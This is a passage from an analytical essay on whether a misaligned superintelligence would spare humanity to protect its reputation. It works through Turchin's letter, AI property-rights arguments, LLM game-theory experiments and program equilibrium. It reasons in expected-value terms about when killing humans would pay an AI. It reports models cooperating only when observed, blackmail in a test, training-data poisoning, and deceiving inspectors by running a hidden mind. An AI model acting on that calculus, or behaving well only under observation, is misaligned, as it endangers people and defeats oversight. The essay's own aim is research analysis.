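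Models also punish erratically. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to destroy a recipient's, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did so in 14 percent of encounters and made the group poorer, while Claude agents almost never did and ended up richer. Later studies used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot. Among the eleven models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell furthest for those that spent the most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that several models punished the most generous contributors, although one larger model targeted the least generous. An observer could hardly take punishment by such models as a sign of good character.

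### Good conduct in front of an audience

A superintelligence that accepted the track-record argument would spare humans because it expected someone to judge it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how self-interested agents behaved in private and in public. The agents played a donation game with no fixed end, and no pair met twice. In one version, only the donor and the recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient posted a comment about it that every agent could read.

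| Model | Donations in private | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat mode) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models. Each of these gave nothing in private but gave most of the time when gossip was possible. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to give even with gossip.

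This is fairly good evidence for one half of the track-record argument: agents with no concern for their partners treated them decently because third parties would hear about it, and a misaligned AI is supposed to spare humans for the same reason. It is evidence against the other half, that observers can infer an agent's disposition from its record. DeepSeek had a perfect public record but gave nothing when unobserved, so an observer who inferred a generous disposition from that record would have been wrong. The observer could still rely on such an agent as long as its conduct stayed visible and it expected further dealings, but neither condition is guaranteed between distant superintelligences.

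Being observed had less effect on whether the agents with human personalities punished. In the experiment by Cross and colleagues, 64.8 percent punished when the Chooser would find out and 48.9 percent when the Chooser would not. If everyone who punished in private would also have done so in public, about three quarters of those who punished in public would have punished without being observed.

The usual reasons for good behavior also stop applying in the last round of a game. The three models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated at similar overall rates, between 52 and 57 percent. But in the final round against a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. A judge who knew only the overall rates could not have predicted this difference, which is the one that would matter to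 humans once a superintelligence had met its last rival.

People seem to consider whether cooperation is calculated when they decide whom to trust. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) found that people who cooperated without calculating were more trustworthy than those who calculated first, and that others trusted them more. People also cooperated without calculating more often when others could observe how they decided, so this behavior can be partly for show. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) also found that helpers who didn't check the cost were more trustworthy, but found mixed evidence that observers trusted them more.

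By this standard, a superintelligence that spared humans after calculating that m × d × V was greater than C would earn less credit than one that spared them without making the calculation. A judge that could see only that the humans had survived might not be able to tell which kind of superintelligence had spared them.

### From players to superintelligences

The human subjects evolved in groups where reputation affected survival, and they may have inherited or learned a tendency to treat kindness as a sign of honesty. Language models learned from human writing, so human ideas about who deserves trust probably influence theirs considerably, though the models don't always behave like people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* found that eight of eleven models began the public goods game contributing at close to human levels, but none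 were close by the last round. Rival AIs on Earth might inherit human ideas about trust if their developers also trained them on human text. There is much less reason to expect those ideas in an AI of alien origin.

The sums at stake were also tiny. In a human study of gossip that Cross and colleagues reran with AI agents, each player received points worth 25 cents per round. Language models play only for points, which they may not care about. In *Outraged AI* (2025), for example, a model could give up as many as nine points to punish an unfair split of 30, but this is a sacrifice only if the model wants the points. Small sacrifices may still be a fair analogy, since sparing humans might take an even smaller share of a superintelligence's resources. The analogy fails on the risk to the judge. Choosers made money on average even when they trusted non-punishers, so they could reasonably act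 on weak evidence, whereas a later AI that trusted the wrong superintelligence might lose everything.

The main limitation of these experiments is that their third parties are unlike humans facing a superintelligence. Recipients in the donor games are the donors' equals, as in the theoretical models. The Recipient in the human trust experiment was powerless but still a person, so a Helper who shared showed only how they treated fellow humans.

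A more telling experiment would show each AI agent how its partner had treated much weaker agents that could never affect either of them. It would measure whether the agents trusted kinder partners more, and whether those partners kept their agreements in a last round they believed nobody would see.

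## Turchin's letter to future AIs: the price of keeping humans

Turchin's letter *Message to Any Future AI* contains the most detailed attempt to work out what a superintelligence would give up by sparing humans. He posted an early version in November 2017 as an entry for a prize in AI alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals their makers intend. By version 0.79, in September 2021, he had collected around 40 arguments for preserving people, in the hope that at least one would work.

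Turchin addresses his letter to a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself and is above human level but not yet a superintelligence. He considers this the most dangerous kind of AI, because it understands little, faces pressure from competitors, and may still have to deal with humans trying to stop it. The letter is a last defense, meant for use if every attempt to align or contain the AI has failed. He estimates that it, or a more sophisticated message, has about a 1 percent chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

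### A pact with three sides

Turchin combines several of the arguments in a pact he calls "AI Elf". Under the pact, humanity builds a superintelligence as soon as it can, with reasonable care but "without any constraints that will damage its future development". In return, the AI preserves human lives and civilization, prevents suffering and respects people's wishes. It spends at least a thousandth of its resources on this, whatever its final goal. The third party is remote observers, such as aliens, the AI's own successors or the owners of a simulation, who take the preservation of humans as evidence of the AI's benevolence.

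Without the observers, the pact would resemble the puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert who can pay only after they reach town. Once in town, the traveler has no reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. Humanity is the driver, and the AI is the traveler. People can't make a superintelligence reward them for creating it, but an AI that expects others to judge whether it did so is in something like a repeated game.

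The pact is also meant to close a gap in Miller's proposal, under which an AI could destroy humans without breaking any promise. If the AI owes its makers a debt, killing them would be a default, and trading partners care about defaults. But humanity never agreed to this pact, and the AI did not yet exist, so it could not have agreed either. Alien observers would have to arrive at the same idea independently, as Turchin hopes many minds will. The terms are also poor for humans, because building superintelligence quickly and with few constraints would increase the danger, and in exchange they would get only a promise that nobody can enforce if the observers don't exist.

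### What a habitat would take

Turchin starts from the International Space Station, which he puts at 300 tons for six people, or 50 tons each. He assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons. Ten billion people would then need 100 billion tons. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²¹ tons, and he counts it as half of the solid matter easily available in the inner Solar System. The habitat's share is therefore

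10¹¹ / (1.2 × 10²²) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²,

or one part in 120 billion, which he rounds to one in 100 billion. At 50 tons per person it would be one part in 24 billion. In a later forum discussion, Turchin proposed a roomier station with an apartment for everyone and put it at a billionth of the Earth, about 60 times the figure in the letter. An AI that controlled the whole supply would hardly notice the difference.

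It would notice the difference between keeping people and keeping their planet. The table uses the letter's figures.

| What the AI keeps or spends | Mass in tons | Share of easily available solid matter |
|---|---|---|
| Stored information about humans | a few billionths | less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| A small group in one base | a few thousand | less than 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Everyone, in a habitat | 10¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
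| A millionth of its resources | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| A thousandth, as in the pact | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁻³ |
| The Earth, intact | 6 × 10²¹ | one half |

The figure of one part in 100 billion covers only bare survival. Turchin wants much more, including cures for aging and the freedom for people to do as they like, and elsewhere in the letter he asks for a millionth of the AI's resources. The thousandth in the pact is 120 million times the mass of the habitat. An AI persuaded by how little survival requires would have a reason to build the habitat, but it would need another reason to provide the rest.

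Leaving the Earth intact takes 60 billion times as much matter as the habitat. Turchin recommends it anyway, because the planet may hold information that the AI will want later and because its gravity makes it less efficient to mine than asteroids. He concedes that the Earth is doomed if the AI is in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects most of the Sun's light. Gravity would offer little protection by then, since taking the planet apart requires only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week.

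Which level in the table an AI would choose depends on what its judges expect. Turchin's pact would require much more than keeping a small group of humans in one base, but he gives no reason to think that alien observers would set the same standard.

### The terms of the equation

Turchin sets the price against the benefits in an equation, where U stands for utility, the value of something to the AI:

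U(preserving humans) = U(satisfying the owners of a simulation) + U(other uses of humans) + U(honoring the pact) − U(ending the risk from humans) − U(humans' atoms and habitat)

The simulation term covers the possibility that someone is testing how the AI treats people. Other uses of humans include their labor, the unique information each person carries, goods to trade with aliens, and help with simulations that predict what alien AIs are like. The track-record argument is part of the pact term, since the observers are parties to the pact. The reasons against keeping humans are the risk that they will switch the AI off and the value of the matter and space they occupy.

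For humans to survive, the total has to stay above zero at every moment of the AI's existence, because the AI only needs to kill them once. Turchin argues that both costs shrink as the AI grows, since Earth is neither valuable nor threatening to an AI that has colonized half the galaxy. But the benefits may shrink too. An AI that has searched half the galaxy and found no aliens has fewer places left where it might meet any it would want to impress, and it has probably learned most of what people could teach it. Turchin accepts that the benefits diminish and asserts that they will always exceed the costs, but he doesn't show why they should diminish more slowly. The equation also has no separate term for the time an AI might lose by working around people.

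### Two percent against one part in 100 billion

Turchin put numbers on the benefits in the later forum discussion. A young AI, he wrote, should give at least a 10 percent chance to being in a simulation and around a 10 percent chance to meeting aliens. In each case he allowed a 0.1 chance that preserving humans would make a difference:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02

Sparing humans would thus remove a 2 percent risk to the AI's survival. Turchin's figures are guesses, and aliens account for half of the risk. His figures for aliens make m × d equal to 0.01 in the earlier inequality, m × d × V > C, so V only needs to be more than 100 times C.

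Suppose a paperclip weighs a gram. The AI then gives up 10¹⁷ paperclips for the habitat, out of the 1.2 × 10²⁸ it could make from all the easily available matter. If it could lose all of that matter, it breaks even when sparing humans raises its chance of keeping the matter by one in 120 billion. Turchin's 2 percent could be two billion times too high and the AI would still expect to make more paperclips by sparing humans.

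The threshold is so low that the resources the habitat would use hardly affect the decision. A one-in-a-billion chance that humans would someday ruin the AI would outweigh them more than a hundred times over. The AI needs to know whether sparing people raises or lowers its overall chances, which can't be worked out from the tons of material needed per person.

Turchin considers whether a standard objection to Pascal's wager also applies to his argument. The wager holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and the objection is that another small chance may favor the opposite choice. He also raises the possibility that an AI would ignore improbable offers of huge payoffs to protect itself from blackmail. He replies that some of his probabilities are not small, and that the AI can make the danger from humans as low as it likes.

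Turchin also relies on the number of his arguments. If 40 independent arguments each had a 0.1 percent chance of being right, there would be about a 4 percent chance that at least one was. But many of his arguments share the premise that someone powerful is watching, or will be, and cares what happened to the humans. If that premise had a probability of half a percent, the chance that at least one of the arguments resting on it was right could not exceed half a percent.

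Turchin had suggested that killing humans would be worth about 10⁻¹² to an AI with a finished Dyson sphere and something like 10⁻³⁵ to one that spanned the galaxy. A commenter in the forum discussion objected to using fractions at all, arguing that the absolute amount of resources matters and that a galactic AI could do more with the same resources because it would understand better how to use them. Turchin replied that extra matter would still be useful to such an AI but would be less likely to change its fate.

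The commenter is right about a paperclip maximizer, which would value the 10¹⁷ paperclips just as much if it already had 10⁴⁰. The fraction is relevant only because a larger AI has more to lose. If sparing humans protects the AI's entire future, the benefit grows with its holdings, while the resources needed for the habitat stay mostly the same. But if sparing them only wins one trade or avoids one limited penalty, even a tiny fraction could be too much to give up. An AI that spans a galaxy may also be too strong for most aliens to threaten, in which case Turchin's 0.1 would no longer apply.

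### Killing is irreversible, but so is losing

Turchin's best reply to the objection that small probabilities cancel out is that killing humanity is irreversible, whereas an AI that waits can still do it later. An AI's understanding of the world will change as it learns, so he recommends that it postpone every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself and exploring the universe. If it must kill, he advises doing so in a way it could later reverse. He adds that judging all his arguments might take more computation than the humans' atoms could provide, so the AI might do better to spare people and decide later.

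An AI can benefit from waiting to decide whether to kill humans, even when the possible gains from killing and sparing them are equally likely and equally large. Suppose it sees a 2 percent chance of discovering that living humans are worth 100 units to it, and a 2 percent chance of discovering that their deaths are worth 100. Killing them now has an expected value of 2 units, and so does committing to never kill them. If the AI waits to find out, it can do whichever turns out better, so it expects 4 units, minus the resources needed to keep humans alive.

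The example assumes that the AI will still be able to act when it learns the answer, which is least certain when the AI is young. Humans might switch it off or build a rival, and it could not undo either. Turchin estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for the AI than going without the atoms in human bodies. If leaving humans alone raised the AI's chance of losing everything by more than two percentage points, that risk would outweigh his 2 percent benefit.

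Turchin argues that killing people wouldn't make a young AI safer. While it runs on electricity that humans generate, it would shut down if they died. Once it has independent machinery, such as a cloud of tiny robots in the ocean, no human weapon can destroy it. He thinks the period between these stages, when humans are dangerous but dispensable, is very short or doesn't exist. Trying to exterminate people would also provoke resistance, and the AI could get what it needed by selling them treatments for aging.

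This argument addresses attacks on the AI's hardware better than competition from other AIs. People who can't hurt a cloud of robots may still be able to train a second superintelligence that can. The first AI could prevent that by taking control of the world's computers. This would be much less drastic than killing everyone, but it would leave people with much less freedom than Turchin's pact promises.

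Sparing humans could also delay the AI's expansion into space. Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth putting off space colonization for more than ten million years. He was considering the human future, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would face a similar trade-off. By his estimate, each year of delay would lose the AI at most about a billionth of everything it could achieve, and a 2 percent reduction in risk would justify waiting 20 million years. So if Turchin's estimate is anywhere near right, the reduction in risk would justify even a century spent working around an inhabited Earth. A year's delay would still lose the AI far more than the habitat would, since the habitat takes only eight trillionths of the matter in a single solar system.

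Bostrom's rate assumes that nobody else takes the galaxies in the meantime. But in a race between AIs, a delay of a few weeks might decide who wins, and Turchin is writing for a young AI under pressure from competitors. The loss from sparing humans is therefore largest and hardest to estimate when the AI has to decide.

### Whether a letter could change an AI's mind

Turchin expects any self-improving AI to read what people have written about AI before it reads about subjects like the biology of flowers. When he posted the 2017 version, a commenter pointed out that someone arguing for his own survival is biased. Turchin replied that this doesn't matter for deals, because if he offers ten paperclips for his life, his wish to live is a reason to expect him to hand them over. The commenter answered that Turchin could be bluffing.

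In the 2021 version, Turchin claims that at least one of several statements about himself is true, among them that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that he knows how to create miracles. He does this to stop other people from manipulating AIs with similar messages, but an AI able to weigh evidence would probably trust him less after reading it. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler objected that Turchin's instruction for a benevolent AI to ignore the letter assumes that an AI can tell whether it is benevolent.

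Turchin acknowledges that a superintelligence could presumably work out the arguments without help, but he hopes to reach the AI earlier, before it makes irreversible decisions. A text in an AI's training data might also affect it without persuading it of anything. In the letter, Turchin worried that the existing literature on AI risk amounted to instructions for taking over the world. Researchers have since tested whether such writing makes models behave worse.

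Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. The model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised this rate to 51 percent, and documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent. On questions unlike those the documents were based on, the good examples lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent, but the bad ones made no difference. The models trained on good examples kept an advantage after further training as chat assistants.

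These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test with a model about the size of its o4-mini, using 230,000 documents from each side of the same collection. The documents shifted answers to similar questions in the expected direction. But in more realistic conversations, stories about good and bad AIs had much the same effect, and when the models acted as agents, neither kind changed the average result. OpenAI suggests the documents may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

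Anthropic has had better results with texts about its own model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65 to 19 percent after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably. In related experiments, improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

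Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on examples in which an AI declined to misbehave reduced misalignment only from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that included more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent. This is mildly encouraging for Turchin's letter, which consists almost entirely of reasons. His reasons are mostly about self-interest, however, and a model that absorbed them might learn to treat people well only when it thought someone could be watching.

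How a text portrays people may also matter. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on documents that differed mainly in the motives they attributed to people who use AI. Copies that had read about exploitative users expected less back in a trust game than copies that had read about helpful ones. Shown a history of exploitation, they sent a person 8 cents out of $10, but they sent $7.19 when a random device with the same history decided the return. Turchin's letter contains threats of punishment and philosophical puzzles designed to halt a hostile AI, so training on it might teach an AI to distrust the people it is supposed to spare.

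A single letter is also very little text. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each question they used. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents can plant a hidden behavior in a model regardless of the size of its training set, but changing how a model weighs human lives is probably harder.

Later training can also override a text that a model still remembers. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) taught a model about a fictional trading charter, then trained it on examples where following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13 percent, although the model endorsed the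 charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while reasoning and then made the profitable choice anyway. An AI whose training had rewarded it for making paperclips might likewise remember Turchin's letter and still act against it.

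## The 2023 open letter: property, precedent and later AIs on Earth

Miller returned to the track-record argument in 2023, in an open letter written with the mathematician Olle Häggström, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a student, Alexander F. Miller. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons to Preserve Humanity* borrows heavily from Turchin and discusses many of the same topics, including aliens, simulations and bringing humans back. The letter traces its argument about property to the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that computer emulations of human brains might want to keep free markets.

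According to the letter, a superintelligence dealing with other powerful AIs might find markets useful, and markets depend on secure property. If it killed people and took what they owned, other AIs might see this as a breach of property rights and become less willing to trade with it. In 2012 Miller had said that sparing humans would show respect for intelligent life. A trading partner may not care about that, but every trader has property that it wants others to leave alone.

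Chakrabarti (2025) reworked the letter as *Epistle to the Successors* and hedged this argument. He advises the AI to protect its future property rights unless it is certain of its own dominance or sees little value in markets. He also points out that property depends on some power able to enforce it.

Alex Beyman replied to the 2023 letter on the same forum, with an AI certain of its hegemony in mind. He argued that a superintelligence spread across a network of hardware need not have an economy. Its robots would be parts of its own body, so it would not pay them wages, and with nobody to trade with, it would have no use for money. Beyman accepted some of the letter's other reasons for keeping humans, but thought a few thousand would be enough, just as conserving sloths does not take a billion of them.

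He is right about an AI that has no rivals and expects none. Guive Assadi defends the opposite conclusion in *The case for AI property rights*, but he concedes that if only one agent matters, no others are left to learn from how it treats humans. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software, the usual route to such dominance, at 5 to 10 percent. The letter's argument depends on several AIs living under some common order.

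### Humans as retirees

Hanson had long argued that such an order could protect people. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he observed that few differences between people lead to war. Nobody fears that right-handed people will massacre left-handed people, because the two groups trade, mix and marry. He expected robots well integrated into the economy to be similarly unlikely to exterminate humans.

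Hanson's post *Prefer law to values* (2009) compares humanity's position to that of someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't need the locals to share his values, but he needs them to respect his property. Hanson thought humans could prosper among vastly more capable robots if the robots used the same law with humans as they used among themselves.

The post doesn't explain why they would. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers an explanation by describing law as a very large group whose members commit in advance to side with whoever is being dominated. Members have two reasons to stay in the group, even if they have no sympathy for the weak. First, anyone who tries to recruit others to rob a minority risks being reported and punished. Second, if the robbery succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities,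 so any of them might be next.

Assadi's example is Alaska. Its property is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution, take it all and win the ensuing war. He thinks they refrain mainly because total expropriation would make every other owner feel unsafe. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he added the case of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war was also going on, so confiscation was not the only cause. The case also differs because the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who grew the grain, while AIs would lose no output by robbing idle humans.

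The fear of being next could still be enough. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the precedent adds r to each AI's chance of later losing everything, the seizure makes it poorer on average whenever

r > h.

The precedent has to add more than ten percentage points to the danger if humans own a tenth of all wealth, but only more than a tenth of a point if they own a thousandth. Humans would therefore be safer as their share of the economy shrank, provided r did not shrink with it.

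Some AIs would be in more danger than others. Assadi imagines three grades of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest. After seeing humans robbed, the A AIs realize that they are now at the bottom. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that the AIs could exclude only those who produce nothing, which would leave a working A AI safe. Assadi replied that the A AIs will also become obsolete while still owning their savings, and that a rule against the idle is bad for anyone who may one day be idle.

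An AI might avoid obsolescence by upgrading itself. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan answered that an AI is much easier to improve than a brain because engineers can record its training data and examine all its neurons. If Filan is right, the AIs that are best at upgrading themselves fear obsolescence least, and they are probably also the most able to overthrow the rules.

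Assadi proposes giving AIs their own wages and property so that they have something to lose. In a related argument, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other. They argue that letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue would reduce the danger. Assadi reads them as expecting AIs to want to hire people, whereas his own argument is meant to work even if nobody wants human labor.

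Even a well-founded fear of being next might not last long in human time. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson 2016) describes a world run by "ems", emulated human brains that think about a thousand times faster than people. Humans live on their investments, and Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that the ems will leave them in peace, just as people today rarely kill retirees for their savings. Caplan replied on Econlib that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent.

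Caplan's figure implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.39. A yearly risk of 1 percent would require a risk of about 0.01 percent per generation. Hanson answered that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what followed the year or two his book described. He did expect humans to have allies in old ems, who would also retire, run at slower speeds, and be as threatened as humans by the fast ems' wars and revolutions. Assadi's A AIs have the same interest in protecting humans.

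### One law for AIs and another for humans

Hanson's condition was that AIs use the same law with humans as among themselves. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to respect one another's property but not that of humans. They point out that people had no respect for the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, had little respect for the property of people from other cultures.

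They also describe a city of humans whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody can say when the humans would take over, but they very likely would. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that humans would keep control of an economy they no longer understood. It bears less directly on human survival, because the city's humans could take over and still leave the mice a field.

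*Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts that a clear boundary between humans and AIs would undermine both of the forces it relies on. When the sides are obvious, AIs can expect one another to join in robbing humans without any risky recruiting. Afterwards, the robbery looks like a special case with a natural stopping point, so the robbers have little reason to think that they are next, and r in the inequality above falls toward zero. The post recommends blurring the boundary with a wide variety of robots and human-machine mixtures, and warns against separate legal systems for humans and AIs.

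The United States' treatment of Native American peoples is a partial test of whether a power can cheat the weak and keep its reputation. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged tribes to take up modern farming, expecting them to need less land and part with the rest. By Assadi's account, this worked well for the Cherokees. Andrew Jackson's administration then took the lands of the Cherokees and other tribes that had made treaties with the federal government, and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this harmed Americans, because other tribes found it much harder to take American offers seriously and the Indian Wars grew worse.

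He describes a loss of trust among other tribes, who had reason to think they were next. He mentions no foreign lender or ally that thought less of the United States. British investors bought large amounts of American state bonds in the 1830s, the decade of the removals. They turned against American borrowers because a run of states defaulted in the early 1840s, not because of the removals.

This is only one case, but it suggests that betraying a weak people damages a power's reputation mostly among those who might be treated the same way. If a superintelligence robbed humanity, weaker AIs could be expected to distrust it, but its equals might not. Weaker AIs also have less to offer as partners, which lowers V, the value of their cooperation. They could matter more if there were many of them, or if they might someday grow strong.

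Assadi thinks expropriation was rarely total, even between very unequal societies. The British, for example, let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. His clearest exception is Tasmania, where rising seas had cut the inhabitants off for about 12,000 years. British settlers found no authorities to negotiate with, killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and removed the rest to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful, sharply separate society of AIs, and in least danger if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside human institutions.

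### A precedent for successors

Even an AI that had beaten every rival might create new ones. According to the 2023 letter, the speed of light would limit a superintelligence's control over agents it sent far away, and these agents might develop goals of their own. Sparing humans would help establish a precedent that agents do not eliminate their creators, so the superintelligence would have less to fear from its own creations.

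An AI that wants paperclips does not value its survival for its own sake, so the precedent is useful only if the successor leaves it something to make paperclips with. Suppose it leaves humans a share s of its resources, R₁. A successor that later displaces it, and controls resources R₂, copies the precedent exactly and leaves it the same share. If p is the chance that sparing humans brings this about, the AI gains on average when p × s × R₂ is greater than s × R₁, which simplifies to

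p > R₁/R₂.

If the successor will control only twice as much as the AI, p must be above one half. If the AI holds one solar system and its successor will hold a hundred billion, p need only be above one in a hundred billion. The share s cancels out, so whenever the bet is worth making, a larger share for humans brings a proportionally larger return. Most versions of the track-record argument justify giving humans only the minimum that an observer will accept, but this one gives the AI a reason to be generous. It relies on the strong assumption that the successor would follow the precedent closely enough to copy the size of the share.

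A successor also needs a reason to follow the precedent. It gains by doing so only if it expects a successor of its own that would hold a violation against it, and the same is true of each later successor. If some generation believes that nothing will ever replace it, the chain can unravel backward from that point, like cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round. Chakrabarti calls the precedent a norm and allows exceptions for overridingly strong reasons. In a footnote, he doubts that it applies to AIs, since ideas about norms come from creatures with short lives who live close together and think alike.

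An AI that could design successors to share its goals would have no use for the precedent. If a paperclip maximizer builds another one that then dismantles it, the successor will still make paperclips. Beyman suggested that an AI could keep distant colonies loyal by sending ships at regular intervals, perhaps every decade or century, with its current instructions and enough weapons to put down a rebellion. The AIs on board would stay switched off during the journey so their goals could not drift. Where possible, the original AI would build machines with fixed minds that could not rebel.

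This might work, although a colony that rebelled just after one ship left could have a century to prepare for the next. A superintelligence should also find it easier than humans did to copy goals faithfully, but a misaligned AI exists because humans failed to do this.

Hanson, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, doubts that anyone could prove that all later generations of AIs will keep the values of the first. He would rather have older generations pay younger ones, under contract, to preserve particular loyalties, which he considers easier and safer. Humans would be the oldest generation in that scheme. An AI that planned to rely on such contracts later would have a reason to honor the first one, with humans, but it would also need someone to enforce its own contracts once its successors were stronger.

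### Programs that read each other

All the arguments so far assume that AIs judge one another by past behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may not need to do this if they can inspect each other's minds. A commenter who debated Turchin online argued that AIs will want the signal that takes the fewest resources, so if a formal proof of cooperation takes a fraction of a joule, no AI will maintain a planet of humans to show that it cooperates.

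Game theorists have studied an idealized form of this since 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's code before they move. In his simplest example, a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz called the pair a program equilibrium. The programs cooperate even though they play only once.

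The arrangement breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the other defect. Two AIs from different civilizations would never have identical code.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), a program whose choice depends on what the other program will do, however that program is written. DUPOC searches all proofs up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The table assumes a generous length limit.

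| The other program | What DUPOC finds | DUPOC's payoff | The other's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | A proof of cooperation | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | No proof | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates only with exact copies of itself | No proof | 1 | 1 |
| Another DUPOC | A proof of cooperation | 3 | 3 |

No program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate. If the proof system is sound, the other program will cooperate, so no opponent can get the payoff of 5 for betraying a cooperator.

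The last row is surprising because each DUPOC seems to need the other to cooperate first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why they cooperate. It says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate, and both searches succeed.

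The same logic can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues also consider a seemingly kinder program that cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect. When two of these programs meet and can search far enough, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect. An AI that let others read its code would have to be very sure what they would conclude from it.

DUPOC would cooperate with any AI that it could prove would cooperate in return, whether that AI had destroyed its makers or spared them. Where such proofs are available, d, the gain in trust from sparing humans, is zero.

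But an AI has to decide what to do with humans before it knows whether anyone will accept its proofs. Let v be the chance that inspection settles the question of trust. Humans then matter only in the remaining cases, and sparing them is worthwhile if

m × d × (1 − v) × V > C.

With m still at 1 percent and d at one percentage point, inspection that works 99 percent of the time raises the threshold for V from 10,000 times C to a million times C. On Turchin's figures, a habitat for everyone takes about 8 × 10⁻¹² of the easily available matter in the inner Solar System, so cooperation would have to be worth only about eight millionths of that matter. Good inspection greatly weakens the track-record argument, but it would have to be almost perfect to leave an AI with no reason to build the habitat.

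### The danger of being read

The theorems assume short programs with provable behavior, which real AIs are not. Assadi describes neural networks as opaque even to themselves, more like brains than formally verifiable software. The theorems also assume that each program sees the other's true code, but an AI could show a visitor one mind and run another, so the visitor would have to trust its own access to the hardware.

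*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes computer-checked proofs about programs like DUPOC and extends the theory to AIs that can only partly see into one another. An AI might be able to question another without seeing inside it, or might know only that the two belong to the same model family. Each program then acts on probabilities about what it is facing. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation increased with transparency. A record of how an AI treated its makers could also inform those probabilities, and would be most useful where the code alone reveals too little.

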